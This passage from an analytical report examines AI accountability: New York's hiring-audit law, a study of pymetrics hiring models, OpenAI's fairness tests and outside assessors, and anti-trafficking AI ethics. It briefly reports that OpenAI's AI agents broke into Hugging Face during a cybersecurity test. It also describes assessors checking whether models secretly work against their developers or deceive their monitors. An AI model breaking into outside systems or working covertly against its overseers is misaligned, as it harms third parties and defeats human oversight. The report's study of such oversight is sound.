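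On the five-step test, the law only partly meets step 2 for fairness, because it specifies a measure but no result at which the tool fails. The city can penalise the use of an unaudited tool, but not the use of a tool that an audit has found to favour men. The law does require repeated checks after release, which is part of step 5.

The law may discourage employers with biased tools from complying. An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence to use in court, while one that decides it is exempt publishes nothing.

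### What employers published

Few employers posted audit reports or notices in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the information a job applicant should be able to find. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices about the use of a tool from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the first six months.

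These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit report might not use a hiring tool, might use one but consider itself exempt, or might be ignoring the law, and an applicant looking at the employer's website couldn't tell which.

The evidence that the law did little for applicants is stronger. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes work with Cornell University and Data & Society, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. An applicant who finds an audit learns only how the tool treated groups of people in the past, not why it rejected her.

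### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, called the city's enforcement system "ineffective" in a review covering July 2023 to June 2025.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but it received only two about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of those calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

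Even with a working helpline, some applicants might still have been unable to report violations. The department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant whose employer illegally failed to send a notice may not know that a tool was used. The fact that the department received only two complaints in two years is therefore almost no evidence that employers were complying.

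The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality and independence of the bias audits, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody had yet proved these violations, but the difference suggests that the department's reviews were superficial, especially as staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

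The true level of non-compliance could be higher. The department chose the 32 companies from lists of employers that had published bias audits, so employers that had not published one could not have been in the sample. Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled the lists.

In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve complaint handling, consult technical experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits every year. However, it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all the problems the auditors identified.

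The Comptroller has also criticised the state government. City & State (2026) reports that a 2025 review found no effective framework for governing how New York State agencies use AI.

### Enforcement in 2026

In 2026 the department became better equipped to enforce the law. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients published in November by the law firm WilmerHale, says the department has gained money, staff and a research and data analysis division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

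The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used in hiring, affect employees. A separate City Council bill would create an office with an online portal for complaints about AI.

Hiring tools are only one of the department's concerns, and much of its early work under Levine has dealt with prices and subscriptions. Law firms also have a commercial reason to emphasise the risk of enforcement. A better sign of change would be new investigations of employers that publish nothing, which the department refused to commit to after the Comptroller's audit.

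### Hiring algorithms in real use

Full compliance would still leave some discrimination hidden. In May 2026, Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, published a study of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers that all used the same supplier, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played online games intended to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from randomly chosen people in its database. The model therefore scored applicants on their resemblance to existing staff rather than on job performance. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

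| Group | Share recommended | Impact ratio, all positions combined | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Adverse impact here means a ratio below 0.8 and a difference that is statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions. When Bommasani and colleagues combined all the positions, every group's ratio was well above 0.8. When they examined each position separately, about one in ten of those with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received 26% of the applications from Black people. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group in each of these positions, 11,513 more applications from Black people would have gone forward.

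Combining jobs can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White applicants for an analyst job, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.50. For a warehouse job, it selects 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 White applicants. Across both jobs, it selects 45% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants, so the ratio is 0.90.

An audit under Local Law 144 would probably have missed this. The department's worked example merges data from several employers, and under its guidance, employers who pool their data need not have used the tool for the same type of position. The required calculations are only a minimum, so an auditor could report every position separately. But an auditor who did only the minimum could have published the reassuring ratios in the table's third column.

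### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also found that some people were rejected everywhere they applied. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each decision were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03), but 10% were. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but the researchers allowed for that and still found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce.

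One likely reason is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad performance could affect applications to several companies. The researchers found no such excess in data from an earlier experiment, in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large firms that did not all share a supplier.

The law's audit can't detect this problem because an impact ratio compares groups and doesn't track one person's results across employers. A tool could have a ratio of 1.00 for every group and still screen the same people out of hundreds of jobs.

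The study has important limits. It covers one supplier, whose games differ from software that reads CVs. The researchers couldn't tell whether the people rejected everywhere were suited to the jobs, and many applicants were outside the United States. The data end before the city began enforcing the law, so they can show what the law's audit method would miss but not whether the law has changed employers' behaviour.

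Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it, but as in Amsterdam, this didn't guarantee equal results when real people applied. Outsiders know about the disparities only because the company voluntarily shared its data, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from doing so. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access.

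### What the law made possible

Local Law 144 has given auditors experience and researchers real audits to examine, and its defenders can argue that a stronger law would need both. For *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits made under the law and built software to automate the required tests. They found problems with the data, the demographic categories and the measures, and wrote up the lessons to help other cities and states draft similar laws. They work for an auditing company, so they would benefit from such laws, but they also have practical knowledge that hardly anyone had in 2021. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) also draws lessons from the law's bias audits about holding algorithms accountable.

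The published audits also helped the Comptroller, whose auditors were able to find 17 potential problems at the 32 companies partly because those companies had posted documents to check. Without the law, the companies might not have published them, and there might have been no department to hold accountable for failing to read them.

This argument is a reasonable defence of the law as a first attempt, but a weak case for leaving it unchanged. An employer that publishes an audit attracts more scrutiny than one that does not. The city could reduce the advantage of not publishing by requiring employers that claim an exemption to file their reasons. It could also require results for each position, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, and make employers justify or stop using a tool with a low impact ratio.

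Illinois addresses discrimination more directly. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments to the state's Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit them from using it in ways that discriminate. An employer whose tool discriminates can therefore violate the amendments even if it has given every required notice.

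The European Union's AI Act covers more of the development process than New York's law does. It classes software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk and requires providers to check their data for bias, manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. A provider that finds its system doesn't comply must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, which on paper is a step 4 duty that New York's law lacks. However, the Act generally lets providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance before sale, while New York requires an outside auditor. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest.

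## Fairness and accountability at a leading AI developer: OpenAI

A hiring tool makes one kind of decision, so an auditor can count how many people it selects from each group. OpenAI's models are harder to check because people use them for many different tasks. An employer might ask ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, to rank job applicants, while one of those applicants asks it to improve her cover letter. Other companies also build products on OpenAI's models, so a bias that OpenAI misses can spread to those products.

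### Ethics and safety in OpenAI's publications

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of its website and reviewed 180 research publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote. They used software to count words related to 75 concepts, then read the texts that mentioned ethics.

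Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, compared with 31 of the research publications (17.2%). The web article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, and the word appeared only in his old job title at Uber. Safety was far more prominent, as these counts from the website show:

| Term | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
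| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment (making AI behave as intended) | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment at the expense of social justice, and they call this ethics washing. The counts support only part of that conclusion. OpenAI had hardly ever used the word "ethics" on its website, so it did not stop talking about ethics there. The counts are also totals, so they would rise if the company published more articles.

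The study provides less evidence about fairness, which is not among the nine terms in its table of yearly counts. Wilfley and colleagues found that "bias" and "discrimination" rarely appeared alongside "ethics", and that OpenAI treated them as technical or reputational matters. But an article about a chatbot stereotyping its users could be entirely about fairness without using the word "ethics".

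Words can also change meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times on the website in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule a program uses to choose its actions. By 2024 it more often referred to governance.

Even a perfect count would say little about work inside the company. The tests that OpenAI runs on its models are better evidence.

### Testing whether a user's name changes the answer

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. In the first version, from 2024, OpenAI told models to encourage fairness and kindness. In later versions, it asks them to ignore irrelevant information and apply the same standards to comparable people. For example, if Maria and Mark each ask ChatGPT to grade the same cover letter, they should get the same grade.

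In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names, which it can remember from earlier conversations. In outline, their main test had four steps:

1. Take a request of the kind that people make to ChatGPT.
2. Generate one answer for a user with a typically female name and another for a user with a typically male name.
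3. Ask a second language model whether the difference between the answers reflects a harmful stereotype.
4. Repeat this for many requests and calculate how often it happens.

For instance, when asked for five simple projects for "ECE", an older model suggested early childhood education projects to a user named Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to one named William.

The researchers covered 66 tasks and also compared names associated with four racial and ethnic groups. They found no difference in the overall quality of the answers. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 1 in 1,000 cases on average, and in up to about 1 in 100 for some tasks with older models. Stereotypes were more common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story. The later stages of training, in which developers reward a model for better answers, significantly reduced them.

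These rates are low, but 1 in 1,000 still means 1,000 stereotyped cases in every million, and the rates for certain tasks are higher than the average. The second model might also miss stereotypes. Human raters agreed with its judgements about gender more than 90% of the time, but they agreed less often about race.

The test leaves out age and disability and covers only English. It changes only the name, but a chatbot might also infer a user's background from dialect or the subject of the conversation.

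OpenAI's name test also covers only fairness to the person using the chatbot. If a recruiter asks ChatGPT to rank applicants, the applicants are at risk of unfair treatment even though they aren't the ones using it. A model could pass OpenAI's test and still do badly in Keita and colleagues' experiment, which tested for this other kind of unfairness and found that models estimated higher salaries for men than for women with the same qualifications.

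### Political bias and system cards

OpenAI has also measured political bias. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), it wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrasing each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting only one side or expressing a political opinion as the chatbot's own.

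OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of it. Strongly worded liberal questions drew the most biased answers. OpenAI chose the definition of bias, the test questions and the grader itself, so outsiders might get different results. It also had a commercial reason to measure this bias, since a White House order less than three months earlier had made neutrality a condition of federal contracts for language models.

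When OpenAI releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, limits and risks in much more detail than most documentation for open-source models. Several cards from 2024 and 2025 include results from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test for stereotypes. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, and asks which one was uncomfortable using the phone. If the text doesn't include this information, the correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype.

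According to the GPT-5 system card (2025), the reasoning version of GPT-5 did about as well as an earlier model, o3, on ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't provide the answer. It did slightly worse when the text did provide the answer. OpenAI still released GPT-5, which was reasonable, since a small drop on one test doesn't show that a model treats people unfairly. But OpenAI didn't state in the card how large a drop would have been unacceptable.

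The same is true of the name test and the political test. OpenAI has ways to measure fairness, but doesn't appear to have published a result at which a model would fail. Judging by the public evidence, fairness therefore gets only part of the way to step 2 of the five-step test. The company may have undisclosed internal limits.

### The embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The promise came after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test in July. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations:

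| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and probably its systems for monitoring models |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

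None of these assessments covers whether a model treats groups of people fairly. For example, even if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests for deception were excellent, that would not show whether OpenAI's models stereotype people.

The assessors can publish their findings, with restrictions. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that it accepts no payment from OpenAI and controls what its report says, but that OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if these removals significantly affected its conclusions. It can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI.

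Apollo Research's agreement is similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its statement that OpenAI can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also request delays. It had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

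These terms give outsiders more freedom than OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that the company reviewed and approved outside testers' publications, and its sample contract treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

Critics say the new programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise,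 but welcomes the programme because the company set it up voluntarily.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic could require some redactions but could not veto their reports. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions.

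The assessors meet part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because they can question OpenAI and judge its answers. But they can't impose consequences beyond bad publicity, and OpenAI decides how much they see. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for each staff member it sends.

The Safety and Security Committee has more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had met no pushback. This is evidence of step 4 for safety, though the public doesn't know what prompted the requests.

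The committee's independence is open to question. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. Kolter is one of the two who don't.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders can also judge OpenAI by what it discloses about its models and how it runs them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough information. The indicators cover how a company builds its main model, what the model is like, and what happens once people use it.

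The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, including OpenAI, and the researchers gathered information on the other six themselves. Companies could respond to their scores before publication.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. OpenAI's fell from 49 to 35, while IBM scored 95. Among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions, OpenAI dropped from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025.

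Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added new indicators and made several existing ones stricter. Because every company faced the same changes, OpenAI's lower ranking is more informative than its lower score. Even so, a company that did well on the old topics could drop in the ranking while still disclosing everything it did before.

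OpenAI scored zero on how it acquires training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that the company named broad sources, such as public information on the internet and material from users and partners. These descriptions are too general to show whose writing the model learned from or which groups are missing.

Secrecy about training data also makes fairness tests harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. BBQ's questions have been public since 2021, so a model could do well partly because its training data included them.

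None of the 100 indicators is specifically about fairness. A high score also doesn't mean a company is accountable, since it could earn a point for disclosing an oversight body even if that body had never rejected anything.

### State laws on large developers

Three American states now legally require some disclosures that used to be voluntary. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

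| Law | Main duties of large developers | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

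New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois will be the first state to require audits of such developers. Unlike the embedded assessments, these audits won't depend on a company choosing to invite outsiders in.

These laws are mainly about catastrophes. California's defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that steered women away from engineering would fall far short of that definition. Illinois's separate ban on discriminatory AI in employment applies to employers, who can't retrain ChatGPT.

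A court may soon consider how far a developer is responsible for what its AI does. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, 2026). If California wins, developers will have a stronger legal reason to prevent foreseeable harm. The case doesn't concern discrimination, so it may not settle who is responsible for an unfair ranking.

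### Whether safety has displaced fairness

Wilfley and colleagues argue that a focus on safety and alignment gives technical and compliance staff more influence and sidelines social scientists, civil society and the communities that AI affects. OpenAI's priorities give this view some support. The policy agenda OpenAI (2026) published in June has sections on young people's safety, jobs, deepfakes and energy, but none of its headings mentions fairness or discrimination. It covers accountability in the same section as the safety and security of advanced models. Companies have also had a political reason to avoid discussing fairness since the US government began removing equity language from its guidance.

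The opposing view is that safety is a broader form of the same responsibility. Safety and fairness both require a company to prevent its products from harming people, and an AI system that attacks a hospital's computers would harm patients of every group. Concern about safety has also produced safeguards that advocates of fairness have long wanted, such as outside assessors and a committee that can delay a release. OpenAI could use these safeguards to deal with bias too.

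This is a good argument for building on safety work, but it doesn't show that safety work already covers fairness. An overall safety score can hide bad results for a small group, just as average accuracy can. Safety work covers fairness only if the company compares results across groups and treats a large gap as a reason to act.

The best-supported claim is that safety has received most of the outside scrutiny and formal authority. The evidence that OpenAI does less about fairness than it used to is much weaker, because the company has kept testing for stereotypes and nobody outside knows how many people work on this. OpenAI could settle part of the disagreement by publishing the largest gap between groups it would accept in a new model and naming who can delay the release if the gap exceeds that limit.

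## Where ethical concerns are lost: AI systems against human trafficking

Many ethical failures in AI development have a commercial explanation. More than 120 of the 161 studies of industry practice that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Developers might follow ethical principles more closely when building systems to protect vulnerable people. AI for fighting human trafficking is a useful test of this because people in the field broadly share the aim of ending exploitation.

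Human trafficking means recruiting, moving or holding people through force, fraud or coercion to exploit them, for example in forced labour or prostitution. Developers have built AI systems to find and support victims, and to check companies' supply chains for forced labour. The Fuller Project's *AI is transforming the fight against trafficking* describes how software at the bank Santander flagged a 34-year-old man's regular payments to budget airlines, mobile phone providers and websites that can carry adverts for sex. Bank staff reported him to Britain's National Crime Agency, and the case exposed a trafficking network.

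Such signs can also mislead. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) points out that supposed indicators of trafficking in escort adverts also appear in adverts for consensual sex work, and proposed signs of labour trafficking appear in ordinary job adverts for migrants. Official records don't settle which cases are real, because they cover only identified victims. Developers therefore have to rely on stand-ins, as the makers of the hospital algorithm did. The Fuller Project reports that a 2016 model, trained on websites advertising sex, learned to treat the word "Asian" as a sign of trafficking.

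### Who took part in the study

Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people between October 2025 and February 2026, for 30 to 90 minutes each. The participants designed, studied or governed anti-trafficking systems in police work, business, research and survivor support. Their projects ranged from early concepts to systems in wide use, and some had already ended. The researchers found six participants through professional connections, five through referrals and three through their own searches. They identify each participant only by a letter because the field is small.

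The researchers didn't watch anyone develop a system or check how well the systems worked, so the study records how people explain their decisions. This is a common limitation. Of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, and only three reported using contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel also interviewed no survivors or exploited workers, so when a participant said that a feature protected victims, no victim could confirm or dispute it. The study included only one or two people from most settings, so it can show different ways a concern gets lost, but not how often each one happens.

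### Four points at which a concern can disappear

Do-Ngoc and Carmel distinguish four moments between noticing a concern and building a response into a system: perception, judgement, situated action and socio-technical materialisation.

Perception is whether someone recognises an ethical problem at all. Participant A, who had experience of police investigations, looked for trafficking by linking visa categories, travel histories, addresses and financial records. If most past cases involved women from one country, a system built this way might flag other women from that country who had done nothing unusual. But when the interviewers asked whether demographic indicators could lead to profiling by nationality or race, A replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry".

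Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that A's investigative outlook made this harm hard to see. That is plausible, but A may have understood the concern and preferred not to discuss it. People who work with the police can still notice such problems. Participant K, a researcher who built tools for police and border agencies, warned about biased training data and the blurred boundary between trafficking, smuggling and illegal immigration.

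Judgement is deciding how much a concern matters. Participant E, who developed investigative technology at a private company, recognised that privacy was at stake but thought that detecting exploitation mattered more. Speaking of child trafficking, E called protecting data at all costs "kind of a hindrance to the cause". K gave privacy more weight than E did. K accepted that linking personal data could help investigators, but thought that identifying individuals made a system much riskier and that human rights justified the resulting limits on investigations.

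Giving privacy less weight isn't necessarily a mistake, since most people would accept some intrusion to rescue a child. But E's position is weak because it has no limit. E would use the data "regardless of any repercussions". Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend that teams record which concerns they considered, whose interests they put first, who decided and why. To keep such a record, someone like E would at least have to say how serious a case must be, and how strong the evidence, before the team links a person's data.

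Situated action is what people do about a concern they consider important. Participant D was building a prototype to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, using data on vessels and administrative records. D believed a responsible tool required long-term work with the people who would use it or be affected by it. But D's fellowship provided no money, contacts or mandate for this work, and D eventually lost motivation. Weak authority and support also hold back development teams in companies, but D's difficulty didn't come from a manager who put profit first. Participant B, a researcher on another project, said the project's team could do fieldwork because it had the "luxury of time" at a research institute.

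Other participants passed the concern to someone else. L, a software engineer who had built tools for investigations, said that whoever applies a technology has to question the ethics of using it. E said that after several layers of validation it was "up to the courts to decide". Ruster compares this kind of reasoning to the claim that someone who makes a pipe isn't responsible if it later becomes part of a gun.

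The comparison understates the responsibility of developers who build a tool specifically for investigators, since they have a fairly good idea of how it will be used. Courts also do little to protect people whose cases never reach them. If police monitor a woman for months because of a mistaken link and then lose interest, no judge will examine the software.

Materialisation is whether the response becomes a lasting part of a system. E's company labelled its data, checked where they came from and spot-checked them for bias. These measures are useful, but they limit the company's responsibility to producing reliable results and leave out whether it should have collected the data at all.

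A response can also go unused or fall out of use. K criticised the practice of treating only women and children as highly vulnerable, which excluded men, and developed a model of vulnerability that put more emphasis on protection, but few people adopted it. Participant F, who developed data tools for charities, described tools that organisations stopped maintaining after staff left. A value can therefore change a system's design (step 4 of the five-step test) and still be lost because nobody is responsible for maintaining it.

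### Two ways to protect victims

Participant N worked for a non-profit that built a chatbot for people who may be experiencing exploitation. The designers assumed that a user might have "an abuser looking over their shoulder". The chatbot therefore has no user accounts and doesn't collect IP addresses, which can help trace an internet connection. Conversations reset after two hours of inactivity, a button lets users leave quickly, and contracts limit how long outside suppliers may keep data.

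E took nearly the opposite approach, collecting internet traffic records, advertising data and material from open and closed sources, then looking for connections. E said that where exploitation is taking place, "they have no right to privacy". It isn't clear whether "they" meant the traffickers, the victims or both.

N and E could both say that they were protecting victims, but they were worried about different dangers. Suppose an employer has taken a cleaner's passport and makes her work without pay. If she asks the chatbot for help on a phone that he also uses, a saved conversation could put her in danger. If she has no phone, the chatbot can't help her, and she might never be found unless there is a trail of payments and job adverts to follow.

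The two approaches also burden different people. The chatbot's design mostly burdens its users, who may have to explain their situation again if a conversation resets. N's organisation was also considering connecting users with human advocates, but this raised difficult questions about consent and how to transfer sensitive information safely.

Linking data also harms people who aren't victims or traffickers and never agreed to take part. The Fuller Project reports that sex workers have complained for decades of losing access to their bank accounts. It also cites reporting by *Forbes* on Spotlight, a tool widely used by American police to search sex adverts for trafficking victims. Spotlight had gathered adverts from genuine sex workers, often without their knowledge. Police used such databases to monitor women from afar but didn't step in when the women were in danger.

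At Santander, a team of about 17 people examines the software's alerts. They can probably rule out many innocent explanations, but bank payments alone may not tell them whether someone is selling sex by choice. Human Rights Watch's *Using AI to Fight Trafficking Is Dangerous* (2024) criticises sweeping calls to collect data on marginalised groups and automate decisions. Santander's success is a reason not to reject detection altogether, but one case doesn't show how many people such systems wrongly flag.

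Keeping the two kinds of work apart can reduce the conflict. Participant G, a researcher at an international organisation, handled data about victims who had received help and didn't share their case information with the police. To let others study trafficking, G used synthetic data, artificial records that reproduce patterns in the real ones. G also used differential privacy, which adds random variation so that nobody can work out a person's details by comparing successive releases.

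Victims might be more willing to seek help if they know their information won't reach the police. G's unit was officially responsible for protection, which made it easier to refuse requests for data. But G acknowledged that someone might eventually be able to reconstruct the original records, and proposed to deal with that when it happened. By then it would be too late to withdraw the data from anyone who had already copied it.

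### Values kept by leaving something out

B's team built a tool for screening workers for signs of exploitation, and considered adding photographs to distinguish people with similar names. Staff who worked directly with the workers supported the idea, but the team decided that photographs carried "too much risk of harm" and left them out. It also restricted access to voice recordings, and had the tool ask workers whether they wanted help to leave their situation, so the team didn't have to guess from other data.

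Without photographs, staff may still confuse two workers with similar names, but there are also no photographs for employers to steal or immigration officers to demand to see.

Leaving out information doesn't always protect people. The hospital algorithm and Amsterdam's first welfare model were biased even though they didn't use race or nationality. Excluding photographs is more effective because the harm depends on someone obtaining the picture itself.

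Do-Ngoc and Carmel use the term "non-inscription" for what developers deliberately don't collect, link or infer. People who assess a finished system can easily miss these omissions. An auditor can test a feature that matches faces, but has little reason to ask about one that the team rejected two years earlier.

A later team may also undo the decision without realising it was deliberate. A partner organisation has already taken over responsibility for B's tool, and the team has adapted its questions and assessment methods for use in other countries. A new manager who noticed the problem with similar names might reasonably suggest photographs. A short note explaining why the first team rejected photographs would make the protection less dependent on people's memories.

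The decision about photographs is better evidence of concern for privacy than of inclusion, because the developers overruled the frontline staff and decided for themselves what was in the workers' interest. B said that meeting real users could quickly change a project's direction, but the study doesn't report whether anyone asked the workers about photographs. Some might have accepted the risk in return for fewer mix-ups.

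A team can also decide not to build the system. In *Reframing AI-for-Good*, Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to examine, before design begins, whether AI should be applied to a social problem such as trafficking. They argue that work on responsible AI often starts after somebody has decided to build. This kind of review might have helped D, since it could have revealed at the outset that the fellowship had no way to involve the people affected.

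### Whether there is a gap to bridge

The usual explanation for these losses is a gap between principles and practice, which developers supposedly need help to bridge. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) gives five explanations for the gap, including the divide between disciplines and an overabundance of tools, and recommends a broad and flexible impact assessment to close it.

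Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, argue that the metaphor of a gap between principles and practices is misleading because it implies that the two are separate, that work moves only from principles to practices, and that neither changes along the way. They studied three start-ups that were trying to develop both, and found that principles and practices were intertwined and that the start-ups' values changed with time and circumstances.

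The trafficking chatbot helps to show how designers give a principle a more definite meaning by working out what it requires. They could not have known from a general promise to respect privacy that the chatbot needed a quick-exit button. They first had to imagine a user with an abuser in the room.

A principle can also lose part of its meaning when people put it into practice. In *The Narrowing of Values*, Moats describes a study published with Sonja Trifuljesko in 2025, based on long-term fieldwork at an AI ethics start-up in Finland. The start-up began with several principles and chose to focus on transparency, which it thought would make the others possible. It then helped create public registers in which Helsinki and Amsterdam describe the AI systems they use.

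The start-up consulted developers, city officials and members of the public about what the registers should include, and had to design them for readers ranging from casual visitors to journalists. By the end, transparency had come to mean organisations reporting information about themselves. Moats doesn't think anyone necessarily intended this. There were practical limits on what the start-up could make companies disclose, and each group whose support it needed influenced what transparency could mean.

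*Public AI Registers* (Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio, 2020) described a broader original ambition for the registers, which was to achieve both transparency and civic participation. It reported that more than thirty AI projects were under way in the two cities. *Dutch Comfort* (2021) counted only eight entries in the two registers combined, though some of the projects may not have been ready to list. It also argues that the registers can make AI seem normal and harmless when they could be used to challenge it.

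Amsterdam's favourable register entry for its welfare fraud model shows the weakness of self-reporting, since outsiders learned about the pilot's bias from journalists.

Moats accepts that some narrowing is inevitable, because nobody can take every action a principle might support. The important questions are how easily people can reverse the narrowing and whether complaints from outsiders can change it. A city could pass this test if residents could demand that it add a missing system to the register.

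### When the duty was already clear

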